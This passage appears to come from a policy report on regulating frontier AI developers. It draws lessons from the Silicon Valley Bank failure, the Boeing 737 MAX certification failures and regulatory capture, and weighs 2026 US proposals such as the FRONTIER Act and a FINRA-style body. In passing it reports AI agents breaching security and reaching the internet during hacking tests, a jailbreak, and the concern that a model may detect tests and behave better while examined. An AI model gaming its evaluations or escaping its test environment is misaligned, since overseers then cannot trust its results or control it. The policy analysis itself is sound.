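The developers made their first changes without being ordered to, and before any regulator had announced an inquiry. OpenAI shut down the hacking test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the unreleased model on 25 July. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and also temporarily halted some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

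A critic of supervision can fairly say that these companies acted within days, faster than most agencies could have drafted an order. Fear of lawsuits, concern for their reputations and concern for the people affected may each have contributed, but outsiders can't separate these motives. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to start again, as OpenAI had already done once, on 7 July.

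## How supervision fails, and what has been tried against it

A supervisor could have questioned OpenAI before it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but questions alone don't make a company safer. American officials told Silicon Valley Bank about many of its weaknesses before it failed in March 2023. Supporters of supervision can reply that every form of regulation has failures like this, and that the only one supervision makes worse is regulatory capture. Experience in banking and aviation only partly supports this reply.

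### Knowing without acting

Silicon Valley Bank mostly served technology start-ups and had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. In a review seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but conceded that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

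The Federal Reserve describes more than a year of delay:

- In February 2021, the bank's growth moved it into the more demanding programme for banks with over $100 billion in assets.
- In November 2021, the new team issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay customers who wanted their money back. Supervisors considered a lower rating for governance, but decided they lacked support for it because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier.
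- In May 2022, they issued urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit.
- In August 2022, they finally lowered the rating, which normally leads to an enforcement agreement.
- On 1 December 2022, the team warned senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that the bank might have to sell bonds at a loss.
- When the bank failed in March 2023, the enforcement agreement was still a draft.

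Supervisory staff told the reviewers that after 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. No written policy required this, and bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, calls the conclusions about this pressure the review's most interesting but also its most nebulous. Supervisors whose bank has just failed have a reason to blame their superiors, but an earlier decision fits their account. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement over its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Understaffing is a weaker excuse for the final months, since by December 2022 the bank had a dedicated supervisory team of 15.

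A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that the supervisors had been assertive enough, but about the wrong things. The open findings partly support this view. Only seven of the 31 concerned liquidity or interest rates, while about 13 concerned computer systems and data. Even the 2021 liquidity examination covered how the bank managed the risk, not how much cash it could raise. A supervisor of AI developers could make the same mistake by approving their testing procedures without checking what their models can do.

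In 1991 Congress tried to force bank supervisors to act, with rules that restrict a bank once its capital falls below set levels. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that these rules had not prevented large losses after 2008, because capital usually falls only after a bank is in trouble. Silicon Valley Bank's official capital ratios stayed healthy, so the restrictions never took effect.

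AI has no measure like a capital ratio, but a trigger could depend on the age of a finding. For example, a developer that left a finding unresolved for too long might face an automatic limit on new training unless a senior official explained in writing why not. Fifteen of Silicon Valley Bank's findings were more than a year old when it failed. A one-year trigger would have applied to the six liquidity findings in November 2022, which may have been too late because the bonds had already lost value. For AI, the deadline would probably have to be weeks. Supervisors might also issue fewer findings if each one could lead to an automatic limit.

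Enforcement after harm has a milder version of this weakness. A prosecutor can also fail to act on evidence, but victims can sue without waiting for an official. But they can't sue before they are injured, and the bank's customers could still withdraw their money until the week it failed.

### Deference to the company

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked the Columbia finance professor David Beim why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the financial crisis. The employees Beim interviewed described colleagues who feared contradicting their bosses, weakened findings to reach a consensus and deferred to bankers. One said capture had set in within their first three weeks on the job. Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts and encouraging dissent.

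The New York Fed did hire new specialists, including Carmen Segarra, whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change her mind. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 after seven months. It denied that her findings were the reason, and the courts rejected her lawsuit without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. The case shows how hard it is to tell whether a supervisor was dismissed for being too independent or for doing the job badly, but it doesn't prove that Beim's remedy failed.

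The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of its certification work, partly because it could never employ enough engineers to do it all. On the 737 MAX, this included work on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software reacted to faulty sensor readings and contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed 346 people. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging.

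That December, Congress gave the FAA more say over which employees act for it, protected those employees from pressure and restricted the delegation of approvals for new safety-critical features. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because its bolts were missing. Investigators mainly blamed Boeing, but also found that FAA audits had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems in how it recorded the removal of parts. The results of the reforms are hard to judge, because they concentrated on design and this was a manufacturing fault.

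An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate to developers, who have most of the tools and the people who understand them. The MAX case suggests that a regulator that delegates should require a new review whenever a developer changes something its earlier approval relied on. The hypothetical developer Calder made such a change when it reduced its monitor's sensitivity.

Prosecutors, like supervisors, can be deferential. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, but only about $244 million of that was a criminal penalty. Still, a crash, unlike a lenient supervisory examination, leaves public evidence and hundreds of bereaved families who will keep pressing for accountability.

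### Jobs, pay and a shared outlook

Deference can become capture in two ways. Material capture works through jobs and pay, as when an examiner who hopes to work for a bank avoids annoying it. Cultural capture can happen when an examiner spends every day with a bank's staff and comes to think as they do. This requires no bad motive, and it would not show up on a financial disclosure form.

Discretion makes both kinds of failure worse because a supervisor who decides not to pursue something breaks no rule. Secrecy then hides that decision from anyone who might object, whereas a judge who is too lenient with a company usually has to explain why in public. The public learned how many findings Silicon Valley Bank had left open only because the bank failed and the Fed released documents that it normally keeps confidential.

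Frontier AI supervisors may be more prone to capture than bank supervisors. Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulators would depend on experts from the industry, which could lead to rules that favour it. Since only a few companies employ these experts, an official who annoys one developer may lose a large share of their future job prospects.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills lists remedies that bank regulators have tried. Regulators can rotate supervisors every five years and make them wait several years before working for a company they supervised. They can examine one issue at several companies at once, divide supervision between overlapping agencies, and have outsiders review it. Wills would also hire people with different views and appoint a devil's advocate.

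### Do the remedies for capture work?

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) examined the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks. The rules on examiners' rotation and later employment had large gaps. The examiner in charge of a bank had to move after five years, but a team leader could spend ten years on one kind of risk at a bank and then ten more on another kind there. A senior examiner had to wait a year before taking money from a bank they had supervised, but could join a different bank immediately. Most other examiners had no waiting period.

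From 2015 to 2017, 86 employees left the OCC for banks or related companies. GAO found that 59 of them had heard about the job through personal connections or an approach from bank officials. This doesn't show that any of them had been lenient. But the OCC also made examination teams delete drafts of key documents and did not require them to record their internal deliberations, so an auditor would have struggled to tell whether anyone had softened a finding.

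The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations but eventually carried out seven. Examiners must now record why a proposed finding did not reach the final letter to the bank. As of October 2024, the OCC had not finished a project to help managers check for conflicts of interest when assigning staff. GAO checked whether the OCC had adopted these controls, which is much easier than measuring whether its examiners became tougher.

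Other regulators had similar gaps. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had no process for collecting information on where its departing employees went to work, according to Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020). American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reports that the OCC abandoned a plan to move its examiners out of the banks' offices because the Comptroller considered it impractical.

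The evidence for overlapping agencies is better. State and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to lower the same bank's rating. A second regulator can therefore catch leniency in the first. However, Silicon Valley Bank had both a federal and a state supervisor, and the draft enforcement agreement was waiting for another round of state review when the bank failed.

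Peer review did no better there. Officials at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington rated the work of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank, "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. Some of these officials had taken part in the supervision they were reviewing. A reviewer from a different agency who had no part in the earlier decisions might have been more critical.

Waiting periods may remove one reason for regulators to be tough. Research on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later joined law firms defending the agency's targets had, on average, pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. This finding may not apply to bank examiners who hope to work for the banks they examine, because their incentives are different.

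Two cheap measures look most useful for AI. The first is to examine monitoring at several developers together. If Calder's supervisors accept six flagged actions a week while four other developers report 50, examining all five would expose the difference. The second is to have officials record in writing why they dropped a finding, so that an auditor could later see whether they had a good reason.

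Enforcement agencies also lose staff to industry, but private plaintiffs can bring cases that a captured agency would not. A more likely problem with lawsuits and investigations is that the penalties are too small. The AI Now Institute argues that some technology companies are so large that fines from the Federal Trade Commission are "little more than a budget line".

### Political punishment

Officials can also be too harsh for political reasons. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that an agency with the power to decide when a model is safe enough to release would probably punish companies that politicians dislike. He thinks the danger is greater for AI because people use it to express themselves, so a government could pressure a developer in order to control speech.

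His main example comes from the summer of 2026. A presidential order had just set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any licensing scheme. When Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using them. Anthropic said it had no practical way to enforce this, so it shut the models down for everyone. After weeks of private negotiation, the government let Fable return with tighter safeguards.

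The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that another company claimed to have found in Fable. If officials believed that foreign hackers could use it, they had a reason to act before anyone finished a written evaluation. Fable came back with stronger safeguards, which fits this explanation. But the controls did nothing about American criminals, who could have used the same jailbreak. Londoño objects that the government relied on verbal evidence, and that Anthropic said officials had tested the model and assured the company it was safe.

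These facts fit either a good-faith emergency response or a punishment. Londoño opposes approval before release, and Anthropic was a party to the dispute, so neither is a neutral source. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported White House request, which suggests that officials' concerns extended beyond Anthropic, though they treated OpenAI more gently.

Londoño concludes that this informal approach may be worse than a formal agency, which would at least have to publish its reasons and hear appeals. He wants Congress to define which risks justify intervention and to limit what officials can do. His example is a weak argument against a standing regulator because the government acted without one.

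Formal procedures can help correct political interference, but they do not eliminate it. In December 2011 the US health secretary overruled the Food and Drug Administration's scientists and kept age limits on an emergency contraceptive. A federal judge called the decision politically motivated and reversed it in April 2013. The correction took sixteen months, which is longer than many AI models stay at the frontier.

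This conflicts with the lesson of Silicon Valley Bank, where demands for evidence and due process helped slow supervisors down. One compromise would let officials delay a deployment immediately, but the order would expire after, say, 14 days unless they published their reasons and gave the developer a quick appeal. They could omit from the published reasons anything that would help an attacker.

An attorney general can also choose a target for political reasons. A lawsuit brings a company legal costs and bad publicity, but the state normally has to persuade a judge before it can change how the company operates. Anthropic lost its customers without anyone first having to persuade a judge.

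### Mandates that grow

Bank supervisors used to consider a bank's reputation as well as its finances. According to GAO, reputation was one of eight categories of risk that the OCC defined for its examiners. This was sensible, since customers may leave a bank they no longer trust, but almost any unpopular client could count as a risk to a bank's reputation. In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation listed gun sellers and payday lenders among merchants that could be risky for banks. It withdrew the list in 2014 after protests. The federal bank regulators only began to remove reputation from their examinations in 2025.

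An AI supervisor could similarly move from catastrophic risk into privacy, copyright or the political slant of a chatbot. Wills fears that this would burden companies and distract officials from the gravest dangers. A statute can list the subjects a supervisor may cover and require a new vote to add any, but legislators may want to add more themselves, as they did with the Interstate Commerce Commission.

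Courts can also expand liability, one case at a time. They can't send staff to investigate a subject that nobody has sued over, so they usually expand it more slowly.

### Secrets in one place

Wills warned that supervisors would attract hackers, and this has already happened in banking. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had been reading its staff's emails, reportedly for more than a year. Some of the emails contained sensitive information about the condition of banks. Some large banks then temporarily stopped sending the OCC information electronically, so the breach also interrupted supervision.

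The loss could be much worse for AI, because a thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without any safeguards. Officials can reduce the danger by examining models on the developer's premises, collecting only what they need, and taking away only their conclusions.

Courts also hold secrets, and hackers have broken into the American federal courts' electronic filing system. But a lawsuit covers one dispute, usually about something that has already happened, while a supervisor would hold current information on every frontier developer at once.

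### Pay and smaller rivals

The pay gap that makes hiring hard can also lead to capture because, as von Knebel warns, officials without expertise may rely on the industry's account of its own technology. Congress has long let bank regulators pay more than ordinary civil-service rates. The higher pay probably helps, although the OCC still lost 86 people to banks and related companies in three years, about 14% of those who left for reasons other than retirement.

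Waiting periods make hiring harder. Suppose an engineer would earn $250,000 at the regulator and $1 million at a developer. If other jobs paid no more than the regulator, a two-year ban on joining any developer would cost the engineer $1.5 million, and many engineers would not apply. A regulator could shorten the ban for junior staff or pay people during it. State attorneys general have the same pay problem, but private plaintiffs' lawyers can hire good experts if the expected award is large enough.

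Supervision can also protect large companies from competition. If complying costs $20 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, but one with $500 million spends 4%. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest combining licensing with support for wide access to low-risk systems and powers to stop companies from abusing market dominance.

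The usual remedy is to exempt smaller companies, but this can leave a fast-growing one without enough oversight. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its more demanding programme from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed Silicon Valley Bank's entry into that programme by at least three years. When the bank crossed the threshold, supervisors had to build a new team while the bank's problems grew. A better rule for AI would increase supervision in stages and have supervisors prepare a team before a developer reached the next stage. Liability avoids a sudden jump in oversight, but it does less to deter small companies that cannot pay damages.

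### Is capture the exception?

Supervision worsens the risks of stolen secrets and political punishment as well as capture, so the claim that only capture is worse is about half right. Supervisors need wide access and discretion to do their job, which gives thieves more to steal and politicians more power to misuse. This is a reason to limit what supervisors keep and how long they can stop a company without a hearing. A shortage of experts and a growing mandate would be nearly as much trouble for an agency that enforced fixed rules. A good supervisor can even reduce some burdens by dropping a pointless demand that an inspector with a checklist would have to enforce.

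*Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that an AI system under examination may be able to understand how it is being checked and plan around it. None of the remedies from banking address this problem, because a bad loan does not improve when an examiner reviews it, whereas a model might behave better when it detects a test. Supervisors would have a slight advantage over a court's expert, because they could compare test results with the model's behavior over months of ordinary use.

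## Who would hold the powers in the United States

How likely each of these failures is depends partly on who employs the supervisors and who can overrule them. American proposals from 2026 differ widely on both. Supervisors could work for the Commerce Department, for an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, or for private regulators that compete for developers' business. One proposal would give Congress the final say over which large AI companies may operate.

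### Cooperation without a statute

For now, the federal government relies mostly on developers' cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

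Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a further accord on 29 September, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but has no legal force. A few days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA.

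None of these arrangements gives an official the right to see a record that a developer wants to keep private.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive reports and license private verifiers. As the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, a developer's duties would grow with its size:

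- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Under Secretary about serious safety incidents.
- A large developer must also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. "Large" means at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years and revenue above $50 million.
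- A very large developer, with at least $10 billion of such spending and revenue above $5 billion, must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses.

Illinois's auditors will mainly check whether developers keep their promises. A federal verifier would also judge whether the promises are good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time.

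The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a lenient test. The bill accepts precautions if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $500 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model passes, even if the developer could halve the risk by spending another $1 billion. A better test would weigh the benefit of each further precaution against its cost, as Shavell's analysis of liability does.

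Verifiers could recommend corrections, but officials would have few ways to require them early. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for stronger tools to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Once one is imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a quick hearing, and the developer could then appeal to a federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

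The bill would make this the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. That would have made the export controls on Anthropic's Fable harder to justify, though officials could still have claimed another national-security reason.

OpenAI's troubles in the summer show how the reporting and emergency powers would work together. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. One of the three is "loss of control", which the bill's definitions don't explain. If that term covered the agents that an OpenAI team saw reaching the internet on 26 May, OpenAI would have had to report them by 29 May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the Secretary could not have stopped the tests without finding an imminent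 risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

A rival bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the bill probably would not have covered it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests.

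Another flaw in the FRONTIER Act, which would worsen with time, is that the Under Secretary could raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If a more efficient method let a developer train an equally dangerous model with half of 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring that model back under the law.

### Trahan's revision

On 19 November, Trahan outlined changes that would address some of these complaints. Federal officials could order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, acting through an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that the revision would extend incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

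The power to order corrections matters most because, before OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, officials could have used it without having to claim that a catastrophe was close. Its usefulness would depend on details such as how quickly an order takes effect and whether an appeal suspends it, but Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

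She also changed the bill's treatment of state laws. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. This kind of override has been the main objection to federal bills. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act had an otherwise excellent framework, but would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws. In a statement on Capitol Releases after the sponsors narrowed the override, Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while still seeing flaws in it.

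Trahan's revision would preserve any state law that protects the public better than the federal one, and override only weaker laws. That comparison can be difficult. For example, if a state required reports of fewer kinds of incident but within 24 hours instead of 72, a court could reasonably call its law stronger or weaker. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by requiring laws to be compared one duty at a time, or by naming an official to decide.

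### ARI's government examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would rely much less on private verifiers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that government examiners do all the checking at first, because no healthy market of verifiers exists. A dedicated team modelled on the Federal Reserve's bank supervisors would examine each developer's safety practices, and other officials would test the developer's models. Private verifiers could help once the government certifies that enough good ones exist, but the government would always do some examinations itself, and it alone would decide whether a developer's safeguards meet the standard.

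This order makes sense because officials who have examined developers themselves will find it easier to tell when a private verifier has done a poor job. The plan also breaks the direct link between verifiers and the developers that pay them. Fees pass through a government-run fund, no verifier may depend on one developer for too much of its revenue, and in the last phase the government assigns one of the two verifiers for each kind of risk.

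The blueprint is most distinctive in its treatment of automated AI research. Developers would file confidential reports every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. The reports would include the share of computing power that AI systems use to do research on their own, and the share of those systems' output that humans examine. If the hypothetical developer Calder let agents take over half of its research computing while human review fell from 30% of outputs to 5%, it would have to tell officials within days. Developers would have to publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would combine the rest in an annual report.

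A developer would face no penalty merely for reporting truthfully or for correcting an honest mistake. This would ease Ramakrishnan's concern that companies avoid looking for dangers, but it would not protect them from private lawsuits.

ARI's emergency orders would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court for an extension. If it did, an order would stay in force while the court decided, up to a fixed limit. Officials would have much less time to act without a judge than the 45 days in the FRONTIER Act. The shorter period is a better safeguard against political punishment, but it would also require officials to assemble substantial evidence quickly.

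A less convincing rule is that later standards may never give the public smaller safety margins than earlier ones. It is meant to stop developers from weakening their promises, but without an agreed measure of risk, nobody can easily show that a new method is as safe as the old one. The regulator could therefore struggle to drop a test that had become useless. Under the blueprint, the whole scheme would at least expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

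### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in July. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

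*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out the most detailed version. Congress would require every American frontier developer to join a self-regulatory organisation. The organisation's technical staff would draft rules, and its examiners would check everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Even models for internal use would have to pass its tests. A federal supervisor, built around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would approve every rule, hear appeals and step in when the organisation failed to act.

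Thomas would give independent members two or three more seats than industry on the governing board. Developers would elect the industry members together, so no company would have its own seat, and a majority of each group would have to approve new independent members. This approval rule could keep out an obvious industry loyalist, but it would also let the industry block a tough critic. The supervisor could veto a candidate but could not appoint a better one.

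One argument for this design is that it could offer higher pay. Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year, and Congress rarely lets an agency pay that much. At that rate, the hypothetical staff of 150 discussed earlier would cost $150 million a year instead of $45 million. He would raise the money through a levy on companies that provide computing power. If they took in $500 billion a year, a levy of 0.03% would be enough. The levy would reduce any single developer's financial influence, although Google would both pay it as a provider and answer to the examiners.

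A federal office might also get more money than its predecessors. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, whereas an industry levy would provide ongoing funding.

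Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) accepts that a FINRA-style body could work, but not if companies pay for the standards used to judge them. It compares that arrangement with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in 2008. Under its proposal, industry money could fund shared testing tools, neutral money would pay for the definitions of "safe" and "tested", and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Companies' multiyear funding would also be tied to guaranteed access, including to unreleased models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its money or its access.

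Thomas wants developers to help write the rules because they know the most, while the Council's group wants to keep developers from influencing the standards. The 737 MAX is a reason to prefer the group's approach when deciding how much safety to require. Developers' knowledge is more useful, and less dangerous, in designing the tests.

FINRA offers little guidance on national security because its examinations don't produce state secrets, whereas an AI test might reveal a new way to attack a power grid. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore decide in advance who sees what. Ratings would be public, findings would go confidentially to the developer, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. The researchers would also rather certify a developer's processes and monitor continuously than certify a model on one day, since the model may soon change.

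The table compares the three most detailed designs.

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | ARI blueprint | Thomas's industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it see? | Incident reports; verifiers see unredacted records | Models, safety practices and filings on automated research | Practices from training data to monitoring, and internal models |
| What can it order? | Temporary limits in an emergency | Compliance with federal standards; emergency stops | Tests before use, extra monitoring and lighter penalties |
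| What becomes public? | Frameworks, redacted audits, model reports and a register of developers | Frameworks, test results and combined annual figures | A register of approved open-weight models |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers for the office; developers for auditors and verifiers | Taxpayers for examiners; developers for any private verifiers | Providers of computing power |
| Who can overrule it? | Federal courts | Federal courts | The supervising agency, then federal courts |

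Thomas's design is the weakest on publication because it requires no public account of what examiners find. Congress could fix this by requiring publication of an annual summary and the reasons for each penalty.

### What the developers want

Google's June policy paper adopted the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). OpenAI would build on the Commerce Department's centre, according to Thomas. Under Anthropic's approach, coverage would depend partly on a company's finances.

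OpenAI's blueprint also includes tests for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a link between these requirements and government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's main requirements depend on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that don't yet exist. It warns that legislators may impose the requirements before anyone can carry them out. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers.

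The New York and Illinois laws are the likely starting point for a federal bill. The journalist Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that OpenAI and Anthropic both helped shape them, so a federal bill based on those laws would meet less resistance from industry and be easier to pass. Their involvement is also a reason to check whether the state laws left out anything the companies would have disliked.

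### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a different role for private bodies. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would write their own rules and compete to achieve the outcomes more cheaply. The FRONTIER Act borrows the idea of competing licensees but leaves the rule-writing mainly to the Under Secretary.

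Competition among regulators could produce better tests than a single agency would, but it could also produce lenient ones, because developers are the customers. The government has to prevent this by withdrawing licences from regulators whose clients turn out to be unsafe. The FRONTIER Act requires that a verifier lose its licence when its models fail to meet the standard, unless it had recommended adequate corrections and the developer ignored them.

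This works well if failures are common enough to compare. Suppose a strict regulator's clients each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a lenient regulator's clients each have a 0.2% chance. If each regulator had five clients for 20 years, the strict one would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe and the lenient one about 18%. Most likely, neither would see one, so the government could not tell them apart. It would have to judge them by near misses and by repeating some of their tests, which requires much of the expertise that private regulators were supposed to provide.

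### Federal charters

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, would require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast, a chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

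The inspectors' powers resemble strong supervision, but the charter is cruder. Refusing to renew it would be no more believable a threat than revoking a licence, and ten years is far too long to wait before correcting a developer's mistakes. Requiring congressional approval also invites the political punishment that Londoño fears. In 1832 Congress voted to renew the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal, and the bank became an issue in that year's election. Separating computing from AI systems would require Google to break itself up, which may be good competition policy but would do little to stop an agent from escaping from a test.

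### Can a private body hold public power?

The Constitution limits all of these designs, especially the industry body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let groups of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. In 1940 it upheld Congress's replacement law, under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved them. A private body can therefore help regulate its competitors as long as the government keeps control.

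Courts are still deciding how much control the government must have over a private regulator. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion would probably have destroyed the firm first. An AI body that could stop a developer from using its models would have the same problem. The statute could suspend the body's serious penalties until the federal supervisor had reviewed them, and let the supervisor issue emergency orders. Hadfield's private regulators would need similar review of their rules. ARI's verifiers are much safer legally because only the government imposes binding consequences.

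A broader challenge concerns who appoints the people in charge. The Constitution requires the President to appoint federal officers with the Senate's consent, though Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser officers. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because it exercises federal power without any officers appointed this way. Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the same argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. This is an advocate's position, but a ruling in its favour would also threaten a similar regulator for AI.

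The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary is less exposed to a constitutional challenge because the Secretary of Commerce would make the appointment. The bill would be safer still if it explicitly authorized the Secretary to review the Under Secretary's decisions, because the Supreme Court has treated such review as a mark of an inferior officer.

### Independence from the President

Thomas says the President can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. So Congress could no longer protect an AI commission by giving its members fixed terms.

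Thomas proposes that only the industry body's own board could remove board members. But the more power the board has, the more its members look like federal officers, whom the President must be able to control directly or through others. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down extra job protection for members of the board that oversees company auditors. The removal rule that would make the industry body independent is therefore also its greatest legal risk. Congress could provide in the statute that if a court rejected this arrangement, the supervising agency would appoint and dismiss the board's members. The body would then lose its independence but keep its staff and funding.

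A federal office needs other protection from political pressure. Written reasons and quick court review help against overly harsh orders. The FRONTIER Act's best protection against an administration that refuses to enforce the law is that state attorneys general can opt in and seek penalties themselves.

### Fines, inspections and compelled speech

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not fine a hedge-fund manager for fraud in its own tribunal, because he had a right to a jury. A regulator that imposed its own fines on AI developers would face the same challenge, at least for violations that resemble traditional wrongs such as fraud. An industry body's fines could also be challenged if courts treated it as part of the government. The simplest solution is for the Attorney General to seek penalties in federal court, where a jury is available. That is slower,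 but orders to correct a safeguard would not need to go through the same process, because juries traditionally decide claims for money, not injunctions.

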